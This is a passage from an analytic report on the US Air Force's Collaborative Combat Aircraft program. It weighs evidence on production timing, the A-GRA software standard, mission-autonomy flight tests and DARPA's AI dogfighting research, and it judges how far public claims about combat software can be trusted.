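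A critic could answer that test risk replaces operational risk only if there is enough testing to find the faults. The Air Force ordered the aircraft 27 days after the YFQ-42A returned to the air. Any serious fault that those few weeks didn't uncover went into the production program, and will be more expensive to fix once there are dozens of aircraft. The Air Force can reply that testing continues and that software is easier to change than a wing. That is fair for a fault in the autopilot, but less convincing for one in the structure or the engine installation.

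Helfrich's claim that "we pushed the envelope" is also questionable. Weight and balance are basic quantities that matter on every flight, and nothing in General Atomics' account suggests that the aircraft was attempting a difficult maneuver. Alexander's explanation that the company was rushing to fly a new and complicated autopilot seems more accurate.

If a crash "validates" the approach, it is hard to see what would count against it, since a clean record would presumably have validated it too. Later losses would be a better test. If the fix holds and the next faults are new ones, the program is learning in the way Helfrich describes. A second crash from a similar basic error would suggest that it is flying too soon.

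Helfrich later said that the crash was not a factor in the decision to award contracts to two companies. Helfrich may have meant only that the Air Force did not keep either company as insurance against the other. If the statement means that officials gave the crash no weight in judging whether the aircraft was ready, it is harder to defend, because they presented the early order as proof that the aircraft was ready.

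### What the milestone dates leave out

Neither of the two first flights tested mission autonomy, the software meant for tactical tasks. The YFQ-44A flew itself, but it followed a profile planned in advance, as Anduril had told Breaking Defense it would. Anduril announced the YFQ-44A's first flight with mission autonomy in late February 2026, nearly four months after the aircraft first flew. That puts the first flight under such software in early 2026, about 22 months after the contracts, when the software was still working through test points.

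The word "production" is also ambiguous. In May 2026, before there was any production order, Air & Space Forces Magazine described the existing YFQ-42As as part of low-rate production. The June contracts cover engineering and manufacturing development as well as production. The budget request that would start procurement funding is for fiscal 2027, which began more than three months after the order. The order was therefore a commitment made partway through design, testing and manufacturing, which overlap in this program.

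After a production order, a squadron still needs delivered aircraft, finished mission autonomy, trained people, spare parts and missiles cleared for use on the aircraft before it is usable. By late 2026, the Air Force had only part of what it needed in each category.

This matters most when people compare CCA with older programs. GAO reports that major Pentagon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, but it counts from the start of a program to IOC or an equivalent date, while CCA's 26 months end at a production order. GAO usually treats the start of engineering and manufacturing development as the start of a program's development, which would put CCA in June 2026 near the beginning of the period GAO measures. That convention understates the progress of a program that already had flying prototypes. Even so, a fair comparison would use the date on which CCA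 reaches IOC, which is not yet known.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from the Air Force and the companies it pays. The dates are reasonably secure, because contracts leave a public record, a crash is hard to hide, and hobbyists using online flight trackers spotted the four CCAs on their way to Florida before the Air Force confirmed the trip. Claims about performance are harder to check. When the Air Force says that an aircraft meets "rigorous mission requirements", outsiders can't see the requirements, many of which are classified. They will also have no published standard for judging whether Emerald Flag succeeded. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Air Force would not say beforehand what outcomes it wanted from the exercise and would release limited details afterward.

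The two offices best placed to check have published little. GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs but does not assess CCA individually. GAO excluded classified programs and some others with sensitive information, without saying whether CCA was one of them. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has no CCA entry either. That is less surprising, because the report covers the year ending September 30, 2025, when one CCA type had been flying for about a month.

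Sharp's study, which predates the first flights, is the closest thing to an outside audit. He found significant progress in defining the problem and obtaining money, but less in developing, deploying and using the aircraft. He thought the program could succeed by continuing step by step, and development has clearly advanced since then. His evidence included Air Force briefings and interviews with more than 30 industry experts, so even this assessment depended partly on people with a stake in the result.

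DOT&E's record with other systems gives some idea of how much to discount an official statement that a weapon is ready. Its testers judge whether a system is effective, meaning that a unit can carry out its missions with it, and whether it is suitable, which includes reliability and training. In fiscal 2025 they found 4 of the 11 systems they could judge fully effective and 3 of 13 fully suitable. Over the previous nine years, the figures were higher, at 89 of 167 and 77 of 159. Those systems range from radios to ships, and some of the failures were partial or fixable. On that record, a new weapon has had roughly an even chance of being found fully effective, and about the same chance of being found fully suitable. CCA went into production before DOT&E had published a verdict on it.

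## Integrating the mission autonomy software

The Air Force ordered its first CCAs about a year before it plans to choose the main supplier of the software that will direct them. Work on that software also started later than work on the aircraft, and the Air Force kept much of it secret until February 2026. The software therefore needs its own schedule estimate.

Officials call the separate purchase "software sold separately", and it depends on A-GRA, the interface standard.

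### What A-GRA standardizes

A-GRA is mainly a set of rules for messages. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026), a briefing by the Air Force group responsible for the standard, describes it as "a platform agnostic messaging standard". It covers messages between the mission autonomy, the flight autonomy, the aircraft's other mission systems and the people giving orders. For example, when a pilot orders a patrol, the mission autonomy receives the order in a standard form, plans a path and sends the flight autonomy standard commands to fly it. Acknowledgments and status reports go back to the pilot in standard form too.

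The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) describes a division of work in which the aircraft maker supplies the flight autonomy and builds a vehicle that complies with A-GRA, and the software company writes compliant mission autonomy for the aircraft maker to integrate. Integration could be awkward for Anduril, which has to fit its aircraft with software from Shield AI, its competitor for the main software contract. A common standard makes it easier to tell whose product is at fault when something fails, but Anduril will still know its own aircraft better than a rival can.

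Compliance with A-GRA shows that a program can exchange messages with the aircraft but doesn't show whether it can fight, because the standard leaves tactical decisions to the vendor. It can define the form of an order to intercept another aircraft, but not which way to turn, how much fuel to keep in reserve or when to give up the chase. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the EOU, has pointed out that the competing programs differ and that some are better than others, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

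The government also supplies a working example of compliant software, a starter kit and a test harness that checks a vendor's product against the standard. In 2026 it published A-GRA openly, so a company can start work before it has a contract. Merlin Labs, an autonomy company, is helping to extend the standard to cover fault detection and recovery, according to FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*.

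### From simulation to tactics

Integration begins with tests on the ground. In software-in-the-loop tests, the mission autonomy software runs on ordinary computers and flies a simulated aircraft. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers add the aircraft's real computers or other components, which can expose timing or memory problems that don't appear on a desktop computer. Engineers from Anduril and Shield AI ran both kinds of test before Shield AI's program, Hivemind, flew on the YFQ-44A, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026).

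The next step is to fly the software on a surrogate, an aircraft that stands in for the CCA. At a test event in early 2025, the MQ-20 flew the government's own reference software in exercises focused on air-to-air engagements, according to ASDNews' *GA-ASI Flies Government Reference Autonomy Stack at Orange Flag* (2025). Hivemind also flew on an MQ-20 in February 2025, mainly to check the A-GRA interfaces.

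Surrogates can also practice against simulated opponents. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy command that buys naval aircraft, describes a demonstration in which Hivemind flew two BQM-177A target drones. The drones received orders from a virtual F/A-18 fighter to defend patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated adversaries tried to enter.

Flying on a surrogate aircraft exposes the software to real air, which a simulator can only approximate. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that differences in humidity and wind make moving from simulation to the physical world "very difficult". But a target drone doesn't handle like a CCA, so engineers have to repeat some of the work on the new aircraft. In mid-February 2026, Hivemind was already on a YFQ-44A and undergoing system-level tests, less than two weeks before it flew.

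The first flight with mission autonomy software is deliberately simple and leaves tactics for later. The flight autonomy takes off and flies to an agreed point, where the mission autonomy takes over and works through a list of test points. After the YFQ-44A's first such flight, Anduril's Jason Levin said the next steps were detailed mission concepts, weapons, flights with several aircraft and work with crewed fighters. By November, CCAs had fired missiles, taken orders from an F-22 pilot and flown in formation, so the program had at least begun most of these steps within nine months.

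### The flights of February 2026

Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the defense company RTX, was first. Early in February its program, Sidekick, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. A person on the ground sent commands, which Sidekick interpreted and directed the aircraft to carry out. General Atomics said it did so "with high accuracy", which is hard to judge without knowing what the commands were or how large the errors could be.

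Inside Unmanned Systems' *RTX's Collins Aerospace Autonomy Solution, Sidekick, Flies GA-ASI's YFQ-42A CCA Platform* describes the test as pairing uncrewed aircraft with crewed fighters, which is probably the program's goal rather than what happened in the test. The account based on General Atomics' release mentions only the operator on the ground, and an F-22 pilot did not direct a CCA in flight until October.

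On February 24, a YFQ-44A switched between two mission autonomy programs during one flight. It took off and flew to a set point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of test points. Anduril's own program, Lattice, then took over and completed the same test points before the aircraft landed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) says Hivemind's tasks included "handling mid-mission updates and initial operational behaviors".

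The exchange is good evidence that A-GRA works as an interface, because one aircraft could fly under programs that two companies had written separately. It is weaker evidence about speed. The switch may have taken seconds, but engineers had spent months integrating and testing both programs before takeoff.

Northrop Grumman has done something similar with its Talon IQ test aircraft, which flew a patrol and engagement maneuvers under Hivemind and then returned to Northrop's own software, so the result evidently does not depend on one manufacturer. But no autonomy software had flown both CCA types in the flights made public by March 2026. Shield AI had flown Hivemind on General Atomics' MQ-20, but on the YFQ-42A only in simulation. The Air Force wants one primary software provider for Increment 1, which includes both aircraft, so the winner will probably have to show that its software can fly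 a CCA it had not publicly flown by March 2026.

Official announcements can also overstate this kind of progress. On February 12, the U.S. Air Force said in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) that Collins and Shield AI had both started semi-autonomous flight testing with their partners. The next day, Shield AI said it expected to start testing on the YFQ-44A "in the coming months". Its software flew on that aircraft 12 days after the Air Force's statement, so the claim was only slightly early, but a forecaster should date the milestone from the flight.

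### From selection to flight

The public record gives two possible starting points for the integration work. *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen* (Albon, 2024) reported in July 2024 that five companies, which the Air Force declined to name, were working on mission autonomy for CCAs. Sidekick flew on a CCA about 18 months later and Hivemind almost 19 months later. In September 2025, two sources told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had chosen RTX and Shield AI to supply the software for the first aircraft. Both programs flew about five months after that report, although the Air Force may have made the decision earlier.

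These intervals exclude much earlier work. Collins credited nearly a decade of investment, and Hivemind had flown on several other aircraft. Five months is a reasonable estimate of how long an experienced company needs to put existing software on a new aircraft when the aircraft maker cooperates. Eighteen months better describes the government-funded effort, including time to mature the software and choose between companies. A country with no comparable software would need longer than either.

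The aircraft were also ready before the software, the YFQ-42A by a little over five months and the YFQ-44A by almost four. Those gaps are much shorter than the year between the production order and the planned software decision.

### The June 2026 software contracts

On the day it ordered the aircraft, the U.S. Air Force signed six-year contracts that let it buy software licenses from any of six vendors: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won options that fund the first of two six-month phases of development.

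After the first phase, the Air Force will compare the three companies' progress and keep one or two of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By the end of the second phase, in summer 2027, a company's software must be good enough for initial operational capability (IOC), and the Air Force will choose a primary provider. Software that meets that standard would not be enough on its own to achieve IOC.

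The timetable is tight. Two six-month phases starting on June 17, 2026, would end in mid-June 2027, about 16 months after mission autonomy first flew on a CCA. Any time the Air Force spends comparing vendors between phases would push the end further into the summer. The Air Force could keep to the timetable by reducing its requirements.

The first phase was due to end around December 17, 2026, and the Air Force had announced no result by early December. A few weeks of silence after that date would be weak evidence of a delay, since the Air Force took nearly five months to confirm the choice that reporters had uncovered in September 2025. Keeping two companies would preserve competition and a backup. If the Air Force kept only one, outsiders might struggle to tell whether that company was clearly ahead or the Air Force wanted to concentrate its money and test flights.

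The contracts give operators some control over what vendors earn. The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software provides a combat capability that meets operators' needs, judged by their feedback and by combat performance. This gives vendors a reason to fix what annoys or endangers pilots, not just meet a written specification. The Air Force's announcement gives no figure for how much of the fee is at risk, so the strength of the incentive is unclear. In peacetime, operators may also reward software that is predictable and pleasant to work with over software that would win a fight.

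Anduril's place among the three finalists suggests that the competition is open. In February, the Air Force was not considering Lattice for Increment 1. Four months later, after developing and flying Lattice with its own money, Anduril had one of the three funded options. A company that loses can likewise improve its product and come back, at least while the six-year contracts last.

### Whether software will set the date

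Software looks like the bottleneck because the airframes have a production order, while the software still has to pass two rounds of competition and reach a standard that no vendor has publicly met. If the software is a year late, there will be no working squadron even if the jets arrive on time.

Developing the aircraft and software in parallel saves time but creates more ways to be late. If each had, for example, an 80 percent chance of being ready by a certain date, and their delays were independent, the chance that both would be ready is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. In practice, a late budget could delay both, so the delays are less independent and the chance that both are ready is somewhat higher, though usually still below 80 percent.

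However, aircraft production faces its own delay. *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) reports that Helfrich said in June that the first production lot depended on fiscal 2027 funding. The Air Force could not start that lot until Congress provided the money. If deliveries in quantity begin after mid-2027, software that arrives on time will not hold up many aircraft. In that case, the software is more likely to affect when the first small unit becomes useful than how soon the Air Force has a fleet, which would depend on production.

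Early aircraft are also useful before the final software exists. Airmen can use them to practice maintenance, launches and simple missions with the programs that already fly. The Air Force could then load the chosen program onto aircraft that its units already know how to operate. This is the main argument for buying the aircraft first, and it depends on how easily the Air Force can install later software on older jets.

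### Whether better software can reach aircraft already built

Bradley (2026), a retired F-16 pilot who works for Shield AI, argues in *Beyond the Airframe* that a hardware upgrade takes years, while a software upgrade on a standard architecture can take weeks. If this optimistic view is right, a CCA from 2027 could fight with software from 2032, and its age would matter much less than a missile's or an engine's. But Bradley has a product to sell, so his claim should be checked against each thing that could slow an upgrade.

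Published integration times range from hours to months, partly because they describe different jobs. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official page for the standard, says that autonomy software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months". The best evidence for a time that short comes from Taylor (2025), *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, which reports an Air Force colonel saying that replacing an operator's interface had once taken four months and now took less than five hours. But that was in a laboratory, and an interface is much simpler to replace than the program that flies the mission.

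Shield AI says putting Hivemind on a new aircraft takes weeks. Levin said the two companies had been working closely on the YFQ-44A for "the last several months" and called such integration a "significant technical endeavor". Weeks may be realistic for a new version of a program the aircraft already runs, but several months is a safer assumption for a new vendor's first program.

Even two products that follow a common standard may not work together immediately. CCAs also use the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), a related standard for messages between military systems. Liu and Noble report that programs have added their own extensions to UCI, so their systems need translators to exchange some messages. A planned new version would give all the programs a common core. Liu and Noble also say that their recent work includes reducing the risk in integrating mission autonomy with the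 fighter pilot's controls. These problems are normal for a young standard, but solving each one takes time that the claim of "hours" leaves out.

According to Liu and Noble, an older interface standard, the Universal Armament Interface, cuts the time needed to connect a new weapon to an aircraft from about 7.5 years to 1.5 years. Weapons pose physical and safety problems that a software update may not, so 1.5 years is a pessimistic guide to mission autonomy. Still, the example shows that integration can take a long time even when a standard removes most of the work.

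**Certification.** The U.S. Air Force has to find an aircraft airworthy, meaning safe to fly, before it flies. Its *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* promises rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". But the engineers' 2025 briefing says only that A-GRA "minimizes" the effects on airworthiness, and Liu and Noble call the effects "reduced".

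The careful wording is more believable. Separating the programs should prevent a bad mission update from corrupting the software that keeps the aircraft stable. But the mission autonomy chooses where to fly, so a faulty update could send a stable jet across the path of a crewed fighter, unless the flight autonomy prevents collisions. Small updates may need only simulation and a short check flight, but a new way of maneuvering close to people will need more testing. The separation doesn't help with changes to the flight autonomy, like the fix after the April 2026 crash.

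**Onboard computing.** Better software may need a faster computer, which an interface standard can't supply. A companion standard, the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture, is meant to let any compliant mission-system software run on any compliant hardware, but compatible software can still run too slowly to be useful in a fight.

The Air Force already has this problem with older aircraft. An F-22 pilot who controlled an MQ-20 in November 2025 used a tablet and a separate computing module, The Aviationist reports. Engineers are exploring whether part of the F-35's existing processor can host the new architecture. The mid-flight switch shows that the YFQ-44A had room for two mission autonomy programs, but not that it could run both at full load at once. The Air Force has kept most of the CCAs' capabilities secret, so outsiders can't tell how much spare computing power, electricity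 or cooling the aircraft have.

Autonomy software can only use the information it receives. In February 2026, the government's autonomy starter kit flew on an MQ-20 in a demonstration of infrared sensing and cooperative targeting, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026). A software update can't add an infrared sensor to an aircraft built without one. A CCA that lacks the sensor can take a target's position from another aircraft, but only while the data link works. Anduril says the FQ-44's simple design and external mountings make it easy to add new equipment. That may be true of a pod under the wing, but someone still has to build, test and pay for each pod.

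Bradley's comparison therefore limits his argument. By his account, hardware changes take years, so an upgrade can take weeks only if the aircraft already has the computer and sensors it needs. A forecaster can reasonably expect frequent improvements to tactics and teamwork on the first CCAs, but should be more cautious about assuming that they will be able to run the best software of the 2030s.

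A software upgrade could reach every compatible aircraft almost at once, so a fleet of 150 CCAs could improve much faster than 150 fighter pilots, who each have to learn a new tactic separately. But if the Air Force relies on one primary provider, a serious fault in that provider's software could ground both types of aircraft. The other five vendors in the pool offer some protection, provided the Air Force pays to keep at least one of their programs tested and ready to fly.

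## Judging how much of the flying and fighting software can do

Frequent software updates will help CCAs only if companies can write software that fights well. Public claims about such software are hard to compare, because "autonomous" can describe a drone that follows a preset route or one that outmaneuvers a trained pilot. To interpret a claim, a forecaster needs to know what the software decided during the test and what opposition it faced.

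The table lists five kinds of decision, roughly from the easiest to the hardest to hand over.

| What the software does | Example | What a convincing test would include |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a route | Flies between waypoints and lands | A real aircraft in ordinary weather |
| Holds formation | Keeps its place beside another jet as both turn | A second real aircraft that changes course |
| Chooses a maneuver | Turns to get behind an opponent or away from a missile | An opponent who is trying to win |
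| Chooses tactics for several aircraft | Sends one jet to distract the enemy while another gets into position to fire | Several real aircraft, imperfect sensors and unreliable radio links |
| Chooses targets and goals | Abandons a patrol to protect a tanker | A mission without a script, in which some of the information is false |

Software can make a harder decision well without having been tested on an easier one. The program that beat a fighter pilot in a simulator in 2020, for example, had never flown a real aircraft. People and software can also share the decisions. When an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in October 2026, he chose the goals and the software chose the maneuvers. The first flights with mission autonomy, in February, were closer to following a route with some changes along the way.

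Permission to fire is a separate matter. A government can withhold it from software that is perfectly able to pick a target.

### Hand-written rules and learned behavior

Engineers can write the tactics by hand. *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021) describes a simulated fighter that switches among four behaviors. It patrols until its own radar or an ally's data link supplies a target, and then it can commit to an attack. It aborts by moving away from the most dangerous opponent, and it breaks (turns defensively) when its sensors detect an incoming missile. When it switches depends partly on two running scores, one for how well placed it is to attack and one for how exposed it is.

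An engineer can read these rules and explain why the aircraft turned. But the rules cover only the situations somebody thought of, and an enemy who works them out can exploit them. For instance, if the aircraft always turns sharply when it detects a missile, a cheap missile fired from too far away to hit it might be enough to drive it off.

In reinforcement learning, engineers write the scoring rules instead of the tactics. The software starts with roughly random actions in a simulator, receives rewards for good results, and gradually changes its policy, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes earlier rewards count more. After enough simulated fights, the policy may include tactics that no engineer would have written.

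A trained policy may include tactics that no pilot would accept, because training rewards only what the score measures. It can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator. Because the policy is a large set of numbers, not a list of rules, nobody can read it to find out what the aircraft will do next.

Many designs combine the two methods. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a finalist in the 2020 trials that used a learned program to choose among several learned policies, each specialized in part of a dogfight. Engineers can also constrain a learned policy with hand-written limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of such limits on the X-62A, the modified F-16 also called VISTA.

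The limits slow an aircraft's approach to danger. If h is the aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, the software requires, in simplified form, that dh/dt ≥ −αh, so the permitted rate of descent shrinks as the aircraft gets lower. With α at 0.1 per second, a jet 1,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 100 feet per second, but a jet 100 feet above it may descend at only 10. In September 2024 the software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The tests showed that the limits hold, but because a human was flying, they did not show whether an AI can fight well within them.

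Very little is public about which method the CCA programs use. The companies mostly describe what Hivemind, Lattice and Sidekick do rather than how engineers built them. Shield AI worked on the research program that flew learned agents on the X-62A, and in March 2026 it announced flights with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in which two test aircraft apparently used reinforcement learning (Shield AI, 2026). Hivemind on the CCAs therefore probably combines learned behavior with hand-written rules, but the proportions are unknown. The Air Force talks of "training" the software, but that could mean that engineers rewrite the rules after airmen comment on a flight.

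A forecaster would want to know whether the tactics are hand-written or learned. Hand-written tactics improve about as fast as engineers can think of situations and test them. Learned tactics could improve much faster, given more computing power and a good simulator, but they could also fail in stranger ways.

### From AlphaDogfight to VENOM

Most of the public evidence on air combat by machine-learning software comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). ACE began with the AlphaDogfight trials, a competition held in simulation. Teams entered software for one-on-one dogfights (fights within visual range) and practiced against one another's programs, simpler programs from DARPA, and expert pilots. DARPA chose dogfighting because pilots must master its basic maneuvers before learning more complicated missions.

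The best program then beat an experienced fighter pilot in all five simulated matches. But the program had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe in training, as The Washington Times (2024) points out. This gave it a large advantage over a pilot who had spent a career obeying them. The trials showed that a learned policy could choose maneuvers at an expert level in a simulated duel, but not whether it could do the same in a real aircraft.

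Moving to a real aircraft took a little over two years. In December 2022, ACE's developers loaded their software onto the X-62A and flew the aircraft several times over a few days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 they had flown 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the test periods.

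That September, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout but never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

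The opponent was real, but officials did not announce who won. Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, came closest in December 2023, when he spoke about DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed combat. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes him as saying that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't specify whether he meant the flights or simulations, and he limited the claim to the way DARPA structured the test. The flights are strong evidence that learned software can safely fly a fighter close to another one, but weaker evidence that it can beat a good pilot in the air.

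Kendall attributed the wins to reaction time. A pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, he said, while the software needs a microsecond. Fast reactions help most in a dogfight, where both sides can see each other and small delays add up. At long range, a missile may fly for about a minute, and the harder problem is working out where the enemy is and what he intends. Success in dogfights is therefore an optimistic guide to how well the software would do in the fighting CCAs are meant for.

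The X-62A also had help that a combat aircraft wouldn't get. An Air Force test pilot wrote in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the aircraft did not integrate real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. In the 2023 dogfights, the software presumably received the other jet's position over a data link instead of having to find it.

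The Air Force has since begun to close the gap in sensors. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an AI agent on the X-62A made 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet trainer in eight flights in April 2026, in a test program called HAVE HEAT. An infrared pod tracked the T-38 and fed the data directly to the agent. But the agent only had to maneuver into an intercept position, and nothing in the Air Force's account suggests that the T-38 used jamming or decoys. The test came about two and a half years after the dogfights with the F-16, which is a long time to add one piece of realism, although the ground testing took less than three months.

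The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) extends the work from one unusual aircraft to a group of ordinary F-16s. Engineers add a kit that lets software control the jet and its sensors without changing the F-16's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of these F-16s in tests in Florida, with a pilot aboard to monitor it, but the announcement did not describe a fight.

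VENOM is thus a way to test combat software on more aircraft, and most of the results are still to come. DARPA plans to use the F-16s in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program, which will fly several AI agents together and work on combat beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was then running AIR, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, from September 2026, describes mock dogfights between AI-enabled fighters as now routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

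### Fighting beyond visual range

Fights beyond visual range have gradually become the main kind of air combat as missiles and sensors have improved, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). The critical choices are when to use the radar and when to fire, and each side has to make them while guessing what the other knows. A radar helps a pilot find the enemy but can reveal his own position. An early shot may force the enemy to turn away, but the missile then has farther to fly and less energy left to catch a target that maneuvers.

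Published research on learning these choices is still fairly narrow. Most of it covers one-on-one fights, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes, but CCAs will normally fight in groups. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses fights between groups. Its method combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search through many candidate policies, and makes the opponents harder as training goes on. The method wins more simulated fights than other learning methods do, which is progress in training but doesn't show how the policy would fare against a squadron.

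The learned skill also has to transfer to a real aircraft. Developers train the software in simulation because data from real combat aircraft is scarce, expensive and often classified. How well the skill transfers depends on how accurately the simulator models the aircraft, sensors and missiles. Companies with Air Force contracts may have much better simulators than university researchers, so published papers probably understate the best current results.

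*BVR Sim* (2026) tests part of this problem by moving a policy between types of aircraft. A policy trained only on a simulated F-16 fought one-on-one at long range in four other simulated fighters, with 960 fights in each. It won 45.5 percent of them when each aircraft had a low-level controller tuned for it, but only 13.2 percent when every aircraft used the F-16's controller settings. The opponent followed fixed rules, but the result still supports the Air Force's division of CCA software into mission autonomy and flight autonomy. Mission autonomy can keep some of its skill on a new aircraft if that aircraft's flight autonomy carries out commands properly, but can otherwise lose most of it.

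*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a learned interceptor moves from simulation to a real aircraft. The first flights went badly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the learned controller or the perception system was at fault. They then replaced the target with a virtual one whose position the software knew. In six engagements with a stationary virtual target and eight with a moving one, the aircraft flew much as it had in simulation and could intercept the target. The controller had transferred successfully, so perception became the main suspected cause of the earlier problems.

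During those flights, the aircraft passed straight through the virtual target and sometimes turned violently to find it again. Training had never covered what to do next, because each engagement ended when the interceptor reached its target. The policy had also trained on information that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, while earlier flight tests had supplied it only 10 to 20 times a second, and a wartime data link could be far worse.

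### What CCAs and stand-in aircraft have shown

The US Navy, which is planning its own CCAs, has given the fullest public account of a tactical flight with software from the Air Force program. It used the BQM-177A, a jet-powered target drone that normally imitates anti-ship missiles. Scott reports in *USN demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A subsonic target* that the first test, on August 5, 2025, covered control laws, the handover of control and some basic behaviors.

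NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes the second test, on December 11, in which Hivemind used two of the drones to defend patrol areas on orders from a virtual F/A-18. Shield AI (2026) says the drones' response to approaching adversaries was coordinated. If so, the software was choosing tactics for more than one aircraft, though the goal came from the F/A-18.

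The drones were real, but the adversaries were simulated. The drones' sensors couldn't have detected them, so the software must have received their positions as data. Neither account mentions jamming or gives a score. A Navy official called it a mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator", which means only that the operator couldn't see the drones, not that they fought beyond visual range.

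On September 10, 2026, General Atomics and the Navy demonstrated autonomous mission planning with an MQ-20, according to Seapower Magazine's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026). This was more ambitious because planning is closer to choosing goals than flying a patrol is, but the battle was again simulated.

The most advanced claim about CCAs themselves comes from Shield AI, which says its Hivemind software flew multiple CCAs in formation using beyond-visual-range tactics (Stassis, November 2026). *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) dates the flight to October 26. Eight months earlier, Hivemind was completing its first test points on a single YFQ-44A. That is fast progress, and it is the first public sign of CCA software choosing, or at least carrying out, tactics for a group.

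But aircraft can carry out the steps of a long-range attack against simulated opponents, as the Navy's drones did, or with no opponent at all. Unless Shield AI or the Air Force says otherwise, a forecaster should assume that the opponents and the sensor data were simulated and that nobody was jamming. If so, the flight shows that several CCAs can coordinate in the air, but DARPA could still be right that fighting well at long range remains a research problem.

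### From a set engagement to a whole mission

A set engagement starts with two sides in known positions and ends when one of them wins. A mission is longer and can go wrong before the fight starts. The aircraft has to work out which contacts are hostile, stay out of range of ground-based missiles, save fuel, cooperate with people whose instructions may change, and get home.

Small error rates matter more over a longer task. If a mission requires 12 important decisions and the software gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it gets all 12 right in only 54 percent of missions. To reach 90 percent, it would need to get each decision right more than 99 percent of the time. A real mission can succeed without every decision being right, because an aircraft can recover from some mistakes, and human pilots make mistakes too. But an enemy will look for the situations in which the software is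 weakest and try to recreate them.

An enemy can try to deceive the software with decoys, false radar returns or feigned retreats. Software trained against a fixed opponent may never have encountered deception. Engineers can add deception to the simulator, but only the kinds they know about, and other countries keep their most effective tricks secret.

A jet that has lost part of a wing no longer responds to its controls as the software expects. An autopilot can crash a jet just by miscalculating its weight and balance, as happened with the YFQ-42A in April 2026. In *BVR Sim*, the wrong controller settings eliminated most of the wins. Software can learn to detect damage and adapt to it, but no public CCA test is known to have tried this.

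Without a data link, a CCA stops receiving orders and information about what other aircraft can see. Its software then has to decide whether to continue, wait or go home. Bradley of Shield AI writes that Hivemind can operate when "the datalink goes dark". That is plausible for flying and navigation, since the software runs on the aircraft, but much less certain for a coordinated attack, in which each aircraft would have to guess what the others were doing. Bradley himself calls it "genuinely hard" to build software that works in combat and not just in a simulator or on a controlled test range.

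CCAs can be useful before their software can do all of this. A fighter pilot can choose the goals, recognize a trick and call off an attack, while the software flies and maneuvers the aircraft. The evidence suggests software is already close to good enough for a first unit that works this way on simple tasks. A fleet that matters in a major war would need reliable group tactics against an enemy who jams and deceives, which nobody has publicly demonstrated. A force that fights without continuous direction would also have to choose its own goals, an ability that public tests have barely begun to measure.

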